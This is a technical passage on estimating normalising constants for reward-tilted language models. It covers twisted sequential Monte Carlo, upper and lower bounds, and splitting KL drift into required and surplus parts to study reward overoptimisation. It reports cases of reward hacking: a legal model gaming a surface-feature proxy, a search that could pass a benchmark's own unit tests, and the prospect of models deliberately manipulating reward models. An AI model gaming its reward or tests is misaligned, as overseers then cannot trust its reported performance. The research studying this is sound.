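Puzzles also show that no method can estimate Z quickly for every reward unless counting the solutions of a logic formula is fast too. Take a formula with n true-or-false variables and a base model that writes down a random assignment. Let the reward be 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If S of the 2^n assignments satisfy it, then Z(λ) = 1 + (S/2^n)·(exp(λ) − 1). At λ = (n + 1)·log 2, this is almost exactly 1 + 2S, so estimating Z amounts to counting the solutions. Log Z is 0 if there is no solution and at least about 1.1 if there is one, so even an estimate with an error just below half a nat would reveal whether the formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves in polynomial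 time for every formula. Ordinary prompts may be far easier, but a general guarantee for annealing would have to exclude rewards of this kind.

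## Token-by-token estimation with upper and lower bounds: twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A developer who can score unfinished text can anneal by length, growing many responses in parallel and shifting computation to the promising ones. This technique, sequential Monte Carlo, splits Z into a product of ratios that are easier to estimate, as annealing along λ does. It needs no Markov moves, because a language model already extends text one token at a time. In the main study of this approach, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) learned the scores and, for some targets, bounded log Z from both sides. Their measurements used small models and outputs of 10 to 20 tokens, so they are an early test of the method and provide little evidence about current models.

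### Growing responses side by side

Let y_≤t be the first t tokens of a response. The method needs a function g that gives every partial response a positive score. The empty response has a score of 1, and a complete response has the true factor exp(λr(y)). The method also needs a proposal m, a model that supplies the next token. This can be the base model itself. One run with K candidates works as follows:

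1. Extend each candidate by one token drawn from m.
2. Give each candidate the weight [π0(y_t|y_<t)/m(y_t|y_<t)]·[g(y_≤t)/g(y_<t)], and record the average weight of the K candidates.
3. If the responses are unfinished, draw K new candidates from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. This copies promising candidates and drops poor ones. Then return to step 1.

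The estimate Ẑ is the product of the recorded averages, and it is correct on average for any positive g, as long as m can produce every token that the base model can. Multiplying by the recorded averages corrects for copying high-weight candidates more often. A candidate with weight w receives Kw/Σw copies on average, so the expected average of any function h over the copies is Σwh/Σw. Multiplying this by the average weight, Σw/K, gives Σwh/K, the same as without copying. The scores of unfinished text then cancel, because each appears in the numerator of one weight and the denominator of the next. This leaves the sum of π0(y)·exp(λr(y)) over all responses, which is Z.

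A run generates about as many tokens as K ordinary responses and also has to compute g. A poor g increases the variance of Ẑ but leaves its mean at Z. If g is 1 for all unfinished text and m is the base model, every weight is 1 until the last token, so the method is the same as the plain estimator apart from some needless copying.

### The optimal twist

Zhao and colleagues call g a twist function. The optimal twist is the average of the final factor over all the ways in which the base model could complete the response:

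g*(y_≤t) = E_π0[exp(λr(y)) | y_≤t].

It is the normalising constant of a longer prompt, one that already includes the first t tokens. Averaging over the next token v gives the recursion

g*(y_≤t) = Σ_v π0(v|y_≤t)·g*(y_≤t, v),

and averaging over the first token gives Z.

On the earlier hard prompt, with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a response starts with an expected factor of 221. If its first few lines raise the chance of a correct answer to 10%, the optimal twist rises to about 2,200, and the response receives roughly ten times as many copies as one whose chance is still 1%. The benefit depends on partial responses giving early signs of success, which is not the case for tasks like guessing a password.

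Some decoding methods use scores that resemble twists but estimate a different quantity. One applies an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, to unfinished text. Another, controlled decoding, predicts the average reward of the completions and multiplies it by λ in the exponent. On the hard prompt, this second score would start at exp(0.1) = 1.1 instead of 221, and would reach only exp(1) = 2.7 when the chance of success rose to 10%. Such scores still give an unbiased estimate of Z, but they guide the copying less well.

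The twists can also supply the proposal. Given g, the next-token proposal that minimises the variance of the weights is

m(v|y_<t) ∝ π0(v|y_<t)·g(y_<t, v).

With this proposal, a candidate's weight no longer depends on which token it draws. If the twists are optimal, the recursion makes the first weight exactly Z and every later weight 1, so a single candidate is enough to compute the constant.

In the three-response example, suppose that A and B begin with the same token and C begins with a different one. The base model then gives each first token probability 0.5. At λ = 1 the optimal twist is (0.2·6 + 0.3·1)/0.5 = 3 for the first token of A and B, and 2 for that of C. The twisted proposal chooses the token shared by A and B with probability 0.5·3/2.5 = 0.6, and then continues to A with probability 0.4·6/3 = 0.8. It therefore produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.48, 0.12 and 0.40, the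 same as the tilted policy.

Even with good twists, the estimate has some noise if the twists are used only for copying and the base model is the proposal. For example, suppose two candidates begin with different tokens and have weights 3 and 2, so the first average is 2.5. If the copying step keeps only the first candidate and its two copies end as A and B, the final weights are 6/3 = 2 and 1/3. The estimate is then 2.5·1.17 = 2.92 instead of 2.5.

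### Learning the twists

Nobody can compute optimal twists for a language model, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate them. This is a small three-layer network on top of the frozen base model in some experiments and a separate transformer in the others. Their own training method, contrastive twist learning, minimises the sum over every length t of the KL divergence from the tilted policy's distribution over the first t tokens to the distribution proportional to π0(y_≤t)·g(y_≤t). Each update raises the score of beginnings that the tilted policy produces and lowers the score of beginnings to which the current twists give too much weight. They chose this direction of the divergence because it discourages scores so low that good beginnings disappear early.

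The twist updates require responses from the tilted policy, which are usually unavailable, so training instead uses candidates drawn with the current twists and weighted by the true reward. As with a trained policy, kinds of response that never appear among the candidates cannot influence the training.

They compare this with three other ways of learning twists. One, based on soft Q-learning, penalises violations of the recursion. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish the beginnings of target responses from those of base-model responses. FUDGE predicts from a partial response whether the base model's completion will have the desired property. Two other methods train a policy and use no twists. PPO learns from its own samples and minimises KL(q‖πλ), while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(πλ‖q).

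### Bounds from both sides

Because Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, the average of log Ẑ over many runs is a lower bound on log Z. The upper bound requires one exact sample from the tilted policy, which the developer plants among the candidates. At each step t, a randomly chosen slot holds the first t tokens of that sample. The other K − 1 candidates grow as usual, and the copying step may replace them with copies of the planted one.

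Ordinary and planted runs are related in the same way as forward and reverse annealing runs: for any complete record of a run, the planted probability divided by the ordinary one is Ẑ/Z. Therefore

average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs = log Z − KL(ordinary‖planted),

average of log Ẑ over planted runs = log Z + KL(planted‖ordinary).

The gap between the two averages is the sum of the divergences, one in each direction, between the distributions of ordinary and planted runs. If each run returns one of its candidates, chosen by weight, an ordinary run returns an approximate sample from the tilted policy and a planted run returns an exact one. Discarding the rest of the run cannot increase either divergence, so the gap is at least the sum of the two divergences between the distribution of an ordinary run's returned response and the tilted policy. If the gap is small, the estimate of log Z is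 accurate and the samples from ordinary runs are nearly exact.

In the three-response example at λ = 1, where the true value is 0.916, one candidate from the base model gives a lower bound of 0.705, the base model's average reward, and an upper bound of 1.137, the tilted policy's average reward. The upper bound is too high by 0.221, which is the tilted policy's drift, and the lower bound is too low by 0.211, which is the centred log-constant. With two candidates, the bounds tighten to 0.794 and 1.038.

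The upper bound can reveal the failure in the earlier example of geometric and algebraic solutions. Suppose the trained policy writes the geometric solution once in a million attempts, and we use it as the proposal with 1,000 candidates and no copying before the end. Ordinary runs nearly always give 5.40, while the true log-constant is 6.78. An exact sample is geometric three quarters of the time, and when the developer plants a geometric sample among the candidates, its weight is so large that log Ẑ jumps to 13.4. The average over planted runs is about 11.4, which is 6 nats above the value on which the ordinary runs appeared to agree. A developer with only one exact sample would still miss the problem a quarter of the time.

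### Toxic stories

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The model generated ten tokens after "Once upon a time, there was a", and they accepted only continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. The tilted policy is the base model restricted to these continuations, and Z is the probability that the base model produces one. Getting exact samples by drawing from the base model until a continuation passed could take hundreds of thousands of draws. If one continuation in 200,000 passed, log Z would be −12.2 and the tilted policy's drift would be 12.2 nats.

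The lower bound from plain base-model sampling generally failed because the samples contained no qualifying continuation. It came out at about −36, which reflects only the 10^−16 that the code adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Copying with learned twists eventually closed the gap between the bounds, even with the base model as the proposal. Using the twists for the proposal as well closed the gap with orders of magnitude fewer candidates.

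Copying made no visible difference with the twisted proposal, where the gain came from a better sampling distribution, as it does in importance sampling from a trained policy.

Training the twists also took 5,000 updates with 1,000 candidates each, or about 5 million sampled continuations. About one in 200,000 base-model samples qualifies, so 5 million would contain about 25, enough to estimate log Z with a standard error of about 0.2 nats. For this one prompt, training the twists therefore took more computation than estimating log Z by sampling from the base model. Learned twists are worth training if they work for many prompts or if the developer also needs many toxic samples.

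### Distances to the tilted policy

The other experiments used the bounds to measure how far trained policies and twisted proposals are from the tilted policy. This is the most important use for judging reward training. The any-policy identity gives KL(q‖πλ) from an estimate of log Z and samples from q. Estimating the opposite divergence, KL(πλ‖q), also requires exact samples from the tilted policy. Both divergences measure distance from the tilted policy, which is the ideal solution, rather than drift from the base model.

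There were three tasks. For toxic stories, the output was 20 tokens long, and the reward was now the classifier's log-probability of toxicity, with λ = 1. For reviews, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the reward was the log-probability of a one-star rating. For infilling, TinyStories had to generate 15 tokens that lead into a given ten-token continuation. Each table cell gives KL(q‖πλ), then KL(πλ‖q), in nats.

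| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

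On toxic stories, PPO was closest to the tilted policy by KL(q‖πλ), the divergence it minimises, and contrastive twists were closest by KL(πλ‖q). The second divergence becomes large when q rarely produces something that the tilted policy produces often. PPO's value was 1.32 nats, 0.25 higher than that of the contrastive twists. This is consistent with PPO having dropped some kinds of toxic story, but the difference is small, so any loss of variety was probably mild.

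This contrast does not depend on an accurate log Z. Zhao and colleagues used one estimate for all methods, so an overestimate of 0.1 nats would raise every KL(q‖πλ) by 0.1 and lower every KL(πλ‖q) by the same amount. It would not change the ranking within each direction or the sum of the two directions, which is 2.30 nats for PPO and 2.18 for contrastive twists. It would change absolute claims, such as that PPO is 0.98 nats from its ideal solution.

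The methods differ more on infilling. PPO and SIXO have similar values of KL(q‖πλ), but PPO's KL(πλ‖q) is almost twice as large. In an easier version with two generated tokens and one given token, the two divergences were 0.52 and 1.09 nats for PPO, and 0.47 and 0.25 for contrastive twists. The comparison somewhat favours the other methods, because they could use exact samples while PPO trained only on its own. In a separate run on toxic stories, switching from approximate to exact training samples reduced DPG's KL(q‖πλ) from 2.35 to 1.51 nats.

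### Where the exact sample comes from

Infilling provides exact samples through ordinary sampling from the base model. If the model writes 25 tokens and the last ten are treated as the given continuation, the first 15 are an exact sample from the tilted policy for that continuation. This works because the continuation is sampled from the base model rather than fixed in advance. A developer with a fixed prompt and a fixed reward model cannot get exact samples this way.

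The general alternative is rejection sampling. Draw a response from the base model and accept it with probability exp(λ(r − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Accepted responses are exact samples from the tilted policy. The overall acceptance rate is

Z(λ)/exp(λ·r_max).

For the hard prompt this is 221/22,026, or 1%, so an exact sample takes about 100 draws. For toxic stories, the reward is the logarithm of a probability, so r_max is zero. Collecting 2,000 exact samples of these stories took several hours, even with a 33-million-parameter model.

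Many reward models have no known ceiling, and assuming a high one to be safe makes acceptance extremely rare. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and λ = 6, a ceiling eight standard deviations above the mean would require about exp(48 − 18), or 10^13, draws per exact sample, compared with 66 million for plain estimation of Z.

Rejection sampling never needs far fewer base-model samples than plain estimation. It takes an average of exp(λ·r_max − ψ(λ)) draws to produce one exact sample. The average reward under the tilted policy, ψ′(λ), is at most r_max, so the number of draws is at least exp(λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ)), the exponential of the tilted policy's drift. By the sampling law of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the plain estimator needs roughly that many base-model samples. Multiplying the acceptance rate by exp(λ·r_max) also gives an estimate of Z. By the time rejection sampling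 has produced an exact sample for the upper bound, the developer has usually drawn enough responses for a rough estimate of Z without any twists.

The upper bound is therefore most useful for testing an estimator on easy prompts or at weak tilts, in the hope that the estimator stays accurate in harder cases. For strong tilts, such as the toxicity probability raised to the tenth power, Zhao and colleagues treated exact samples as unavailable and had only the lower bound. Rejection sampling would still be valid, since the tenth power of a probability is at most 1, but it would accept even fewer stories. One sample from this target was a harmless story about a girl whose thumb gets stuck in her shoe. The classifier gave it an 88% probability of being toxic, probably because of words such as "suck" and "hurt".

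A response from the trained policy cannot replace the exact sample. In the geometry example, the policy's response would almost never be geometric, so planting it would give 5.40, the same as the lower bound, and the gap would be zero.

### How accurate the twists must be

A twist network makes a small error at every step, and these errors can accumulate over a long response. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out how small the errors must be. They assume that, for every partial response, g(y_≤t) and the average of g over the base model's next steps agree to within a factor of 1 + ε. The recursion then holds approximately, and they call the discrepancy the Bellman error. A step can be a token or a whole sentence, and T is the number of steps.

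They prove that any algorithm which only samples next steps from the base model and looks up g needs, in the worst case, on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) operations to sample the tilted policy even roughly. With ε = 0.1 this is about 600 for 100 steps but 4 × 10^27 for 1,000 steps. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the expression stays bounded, and sequential Monte Carlo can succeed in polynomial time. With the base model as the proposal, a sufficient number of candidates is

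K = L⁶·T·(1 + ε)^(6(T−1))/(2δ),

where δ is the permitted total variation distance and L is the largest factor by which g can change in one step. For T = 100, ε = 0.01, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is 11.8 million candidates. The guarantee covers the worst case, so far fewer may be enough in practice.

Zhu and Lu bound the error of the samples, not of Ẑ, but their condition can also be used to bound the error of an estimate of log Z that needs no sequential Monte Carlo. If the condition holds at every step, including the first, and g equals exp(λr) for complete responses, then combining the bounds from all T steps puts the network's prediction for the empty response within a factor of (1 + ε)^T of Z. The logarithm of that prediction is therefore within Tε nats of log Z, or within 1 nat when ε = 1/T.

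The condition must hold for every partial response, but a developer can check it only on those that appear in samples. The hidden kind of response described earlier has a base probability of exp(−20) and a reward of 3. A network whose training never included such a response could satisfy the condition on every sampled text and still miss all 10 nats of the log-constant at λ = 10.

### Larger models

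Two other papers from 2026 run sequential Monte Carlo on 2024 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Neither paper checks an estimate of Z against an upper bound or a known value in its main experiments, and the main results of Zhu and Lu are theoretical. This work therefore does not test how accurate these estimates are for models of current size.

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate the optimal twist when they need it instead of training a twist network. They let the model continue a partial response, then score the continuations. This is the plain estimator applied to a longer prompt, and with the two continuations they use, it will usually miss rare successes. They generate 16 candidates in blocks of 64 or 512 tokens. Copying can leave many candidates with the same beginning, so they then use Metropolis–Hastings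 moves to rewrite the last block of low-reward duplicates.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 79.0% on MATH500, compared with 71.0% for sequential Monte Carlo without the continuations and moves, and 74.0% for GRPO. On HumanEval the scores were 87.8%, 78.7% and 56.1% respectively. The comparison with GRPO on HumanEval means little, because the GRPO model was trained on mathematics. Both the HumanEval reward and the benchmark's scoring also rely on unit tests. If these are the same tests, the search could use the benchmark's own tests to find answers that pass.

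Multiplying the average weights of this sampler would not give an unbiased estimate of a normalising constant. The proof of unbiasedness requires each Metropolis–Hastings move to leave the current target distribution unchanged, but here the moves and the weights use different targets, which Markovic-Voronov and colleagues chose to save computation. Both targets also sharpen the base model by raising its probabilities to the power of 4, so even a corrected estimate would apply to a tilt of the sharpened model instead of the original one.

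Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compute an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant for a combination of two models, or of two prompts for one model. They form the combination by applying a function such as the product or the minimum to the probabilities of whole texts. The twist applies the same function to the probabilities of partial texts. They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Phi-4 with ten candidates. When the two models divide text into different tokens, the algorithm works byte by byte.

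Chan and colleagues use the average of log Ẑ to measure how well the sampler approximates its target. For products and minimums, a higher value mostly went with higher accuracy on the tasks. This works as a relative measure because the true constant is fixed for a given problem, so a higher lower bound means a smaller gap. The size of the remaining gap is unknown. A weighted average of two models would be an easy test, because its constant is exactly 1 and the probabilities of partial texts are perfect twists. They instead report a related check on accuracy. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of an equally weighted average approaches the mean accuracy of the two models, as it should.

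Their product could also combine a base model with its trained version. With weights 1 − s and s, the constant is Z_s = Σ_y π0(y)^(1−s)·q(y)^s, which does not involve the reward. As s approaches 1, −log(Z_s)/(1 − s) approaches the drift KL(q‖π0). In the three-response example with q = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), this ratio is 0.195 at s = 0.5 and 0.357 at s = 0.9, and the drift is 0.396. Averaging log(q(y)/π0(y)) over responses from q gives the drift directly, so Z_s has no practical advantage for measuring it.

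## Does the constant measure optimisation pressure? The reward overoptimisation experiments

Training optimises a proxy reward that only approximates the gold reward, which represents what people want. Selecting for the proxy usually raises the gold reward at first and then lowers it, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. A measure of optimisation pressure should rise as training selects harder for the proxy and stay the same under changes unrelated to the proxy. Its values should be comparable across training methods. Ideally, it would also predict when the gold reward starts to fall.

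The log-constant at the λ used in training cannot measure optimisation pressure, because it is the same before and after training. Drift changes with training, and nearly all the experiments use drift as their measure.

### The founding experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in their place. They took 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the one that the gold model scored higher as the preferred response. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results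 with both the proxy and the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the drift. This is a natural scale because the best possible gain is proportional to d when rewards are normally distributed. The following curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward began to fall at a larger d. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for proxies of every size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

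One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the gold model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

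Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the gold reward, and also to damage it. The drift of best-of-n grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and the drift grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well as a measure within one method but should not be used to compare methods. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward. For example, if a policy opens every response with a phrase that the base model uses once in a thousand responses, it has drifted by at least log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, even if the reward model ignores the phrase. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

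Even within one method, drift alone does not predict when the gold reward will fall. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but the KL at the peak changed with the size of the proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

### Later experiments on drift and gold reward

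DPO and similar methods train on preference data without a separate reward model, so there is no explicit proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation in these methods too. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts using DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. In place of the gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

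The win rate mostly rose and then fell as the drift grew. With a weak penalty, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which had fitted best-of-n, did about equally well. These data therefore don't establish which of those two formulas is better.

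Similar amounts of drift can also accompany different outcomes in models of different sizes trained on the same objective. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies an objective that rewards a policy for staying random instead of for staying close to the base model. The KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse in Pythia 1B and 6.9B, but Pythia 2.8B severely overoptimised at a similar KL.

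The amount of preference data matters too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the synthetic design with newer models. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts.

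They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted drift and p the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Drift beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise this limit, because the data contain no more information about which responses are good. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the threshold is 6.4 nats. The formula explains why the gold reward should stop rising but not why it falls. In this construction, the proxy is the best estimate of the gold reward given the data, so selecting harder for it never lowers the expected gold reward.

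In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew in proportion to √(log M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between reward models, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Its advantage over log M was not statistically significant for that proxy but was for the 4-billion-parameter one. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with an estimate of the tilted policy, computed by reweighting the 8,192 responses. They trained no policies by reinforcement learning, so their results cover only the ideal solution and best-of-n.

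### Splitting the drift into required and surplus

The normalising constant makes it possible to separate the drift that the reward called for from the rest. Let R be the trained policy's average proxy reward on a prompt. The average reward of the tilted policy, ψ′(λ), rises continuously with λ, so if R lies between the base model's average and the highest reward available, exactly one λ gives ψ′(λ) = R. The any-policy identity, ψ(λ) = λR − KL(q‖π0) + KL(q‖πλ), then holds for the trained policy q and also for πλ, where the last term is zero. Subtracting one from the other gives

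KL(q‖π0) = KL(πλ‖π0) + KL(q‖πλ).

KL(πλ‖π0) is the required drift. No policy can reach an average reward of R with less drift, because the surplus drift, KL(q‖πλ), is never negative.

This λ comes from the trained policy's behaviour, not the training settings, so the split also works for runs that stopped early and for runs without a KL penalty, like most of those by Gao and colleagues, for which the nominal λ would be infinite. In the three-response example, the trained policy (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) is 0.029 nats from the tilted policy at λ = 1, but only 0.005 nats from the one at λ = 1.346, which has the same average reward of 1.283. The trained policy had drifted further from the base model than the tilted policy at λ = 1, but 0.391 of its 0.396 nats of drift were required to reach that reward.

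Two models with the same drift can have very different splits. If the base model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the required drift is R²/2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (nats) | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Average reward R | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Required drift (nats) | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Surplus drift (nats) | 1.9 | 6.0 |

The two models have the same total drift from the base model. Their required drift shows that training selected for the reward about three times as strongly in model 1 as in model 2. Most of the change in model 2 did not increase the reward.

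Real scores need not be normal. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of four prompts, and all four had a longer lower tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A short upper tail makes high rewards harder to reach, so the required drift is larger than R²/2. This is why we need an estimate of ψ.

With several prompts, λ can be chosen separately for each prompt or once for all of them. Both choices are legitimate, but their results are not interchangeable. Suppose a policy averages 3 and 1 on two prompts with standard normal rewards. Matching each prompt separately gives required drifts of 4.5 and 0.5 nats, an average of 2.5. A single λ of 2 gives the same overall average reward, 2, with an average drift of only 2 nats. Under the single λ, the other 0.5 nats count as surplus, because the policy distributed its drift unevenly across the prompts.

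The required drift is also the maximum of λR − ψ(λ) over λ, so a small error in λ matters little, but an error in ψ changes the result by the same amount. The estimate of ψ from base-model samples, log Ẑ, is too low on average, so the estimated required drift is too high on average and the surplus too low. If the trained policy's average reward exceeds the best score in the sample, no λ can match it. The number of samples needed depends on the required drift, not the total drift. Model 2 in the table above has a required drift of 2 nats and a total drift of 8, so about exp(2), or 7, base-model responses would be enough, up to the usual factor for the spread of the weights.

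The split is useless with DPO's implicit reward, β·log(q/π0). Tilting the base model by that reward at λ = 1/β gives back q, so the surplus is zero however the model was trained. A developer would have to score the responses with a separate reward model, and the split would then depend on the model they chose.

### Trained models against the best trade-off

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, came closest to measuring this split on real models. They sampled 10,000 responses per prompt from the base model, estimated Z, and used it to compute the average reward and drift of the tilted policy for many values of λ. This gives a curve of the best possible reward for each amount of drift. They plotted best-of-n and models trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO against this curve. The two tasks were giving safe answers to harmful prompts, using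 Zephyr-7B, and summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia-1B. The table shows the largest gain in average reward that each method reached in an extensive search over training settings, within the range of drift covered by the estimated curve.

| Method | Safety, up to 9.14 nats | Summaries, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
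| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare rewards at equal drift, whereas the surplus compares drifts at equal reward. We can roughly convert one to the other because the curve of best possible reward against drift is concave. It rises from zero to 2.764 over 9.14 nats, so reaching GRPO's reward of 2.117 requires at most 9.14·2.117/2.764 = 7.0 nats. A GRPO model that drifted 9.14 nats to reach that reward would have a surplus of at least 2.1 nats. DPO is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it never trained on the reward model that produced the scores.

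The estimates are least reliable at the high end of the curve. With 10,000 equally weighted samples, an estimated drift cannot exceed log 10,000 = 9.21 nats, and the safety curve ends at 9.14. At that point the estimated policy almost always picks the highest-scoring of the 10,000 responses, as best-of-10,000 does, so the two would agree even if the true limit were much higher. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that samples of 10 or 100 responses underestimate the achievable reward, while the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 nearly coincide over most of the range. The trained models' shortfall is therefore probably real, and if anything underestimated at high drift.

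Surplus drift may also make a model worse at tasks it wasn't fine-tuned on. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured how much its performance on other tasks fell. For the same performance on the new task, supervised fine-tuning caused much more of this forgetting than GRPO without a KL penalty. The KL between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

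Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a small image network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The network output a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. They calculated which of these policies was closest to the base model in KL and used it to label the training data. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So a policy that reaches the same reward with less drift seems to keep more of its other abilities. However, their law for forgetting uses KL(π0‖q), the reverse of the KL that measures drift here, so the surplus as defined here might predict forgetting less well.

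Reinforcement learning seems to use little KL in this study and a lot in the one by Gao and colleagues because the studies compare it with different methods. It used less KL than supervised fine-tuning on arbitrary correct answers in this study, but more than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' study. Best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL.

### Required drift is the proxy score in other units

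Required drift meets the first two criteria. It rises with selection for the proxy and is unaffected by changes that leave the average proxy reward the same, such as the habitual opening phrase. Multiplying all rewards by a constant, or adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt, does not change it either. The tilt strength λ, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call the "optimization pressure", does depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward halves the λ that gives the same policy.

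However, for a fixed prompt, base model and reward, required drift depends only on the trained policy's average proxy reward, R. Its slope with respect to R is λ, which is positive above the base model's average, so required drift increases with R there. The constant converts the proxy score into nats, which is useful for comparing reward models with different scales, but for a single reward model it would rank policies on a prompt exactly as the raw score does.

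Gao and colleagues offer indirect evidence on whether this conversion helps to compare methods. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead of KL, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. We would expect this if reinforcement learning had a large surplus and the gold reward depended mainly on the required part, but this explanation is an inference, since they computed neither part. Even so, reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

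Another experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests the opposite. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold reward at that KL unchanged. The penalised runs thus had more required drift and less surplus for the same total. Total drift predicted the gold reward better than the proxy score did, and so would also have predicted it better than required drift. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, required drift can't replace total drift as a predictor, even for a single method.

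Required drift also doesn't measure how much the selection improved the gold reward. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normal, and has a standard deviation of 1. Gao and colleagues derive that a response's expected gain in gold reward is then its gain in proxy reward times the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance. A policy that selects only through the proxy score and averages a score of 3 has a required drift of 4.5 nats. Its gain in gold reward is 2.7 if the gold reward accounts for 90% of the variance, but 0.3 if it accounts for 10%. The base model's proxy scores have the same distribution in both cases, so Z is identical at every λ.

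In this model the gold reward never falls, however hard the policy selects. Gao and colleagues did observe falls, which must therefore have another cause. They mainly blame the proxy's unreliable scores on responses unlike those it was trained on. Errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution can also cause a fall.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case with almost no good selection. A legal reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning against a proxy that rewards surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Required drift on a fixed set of prompts would have risen with the proxy reward and would not have shown that the answers were no better.

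### Finding the peak with gold scores

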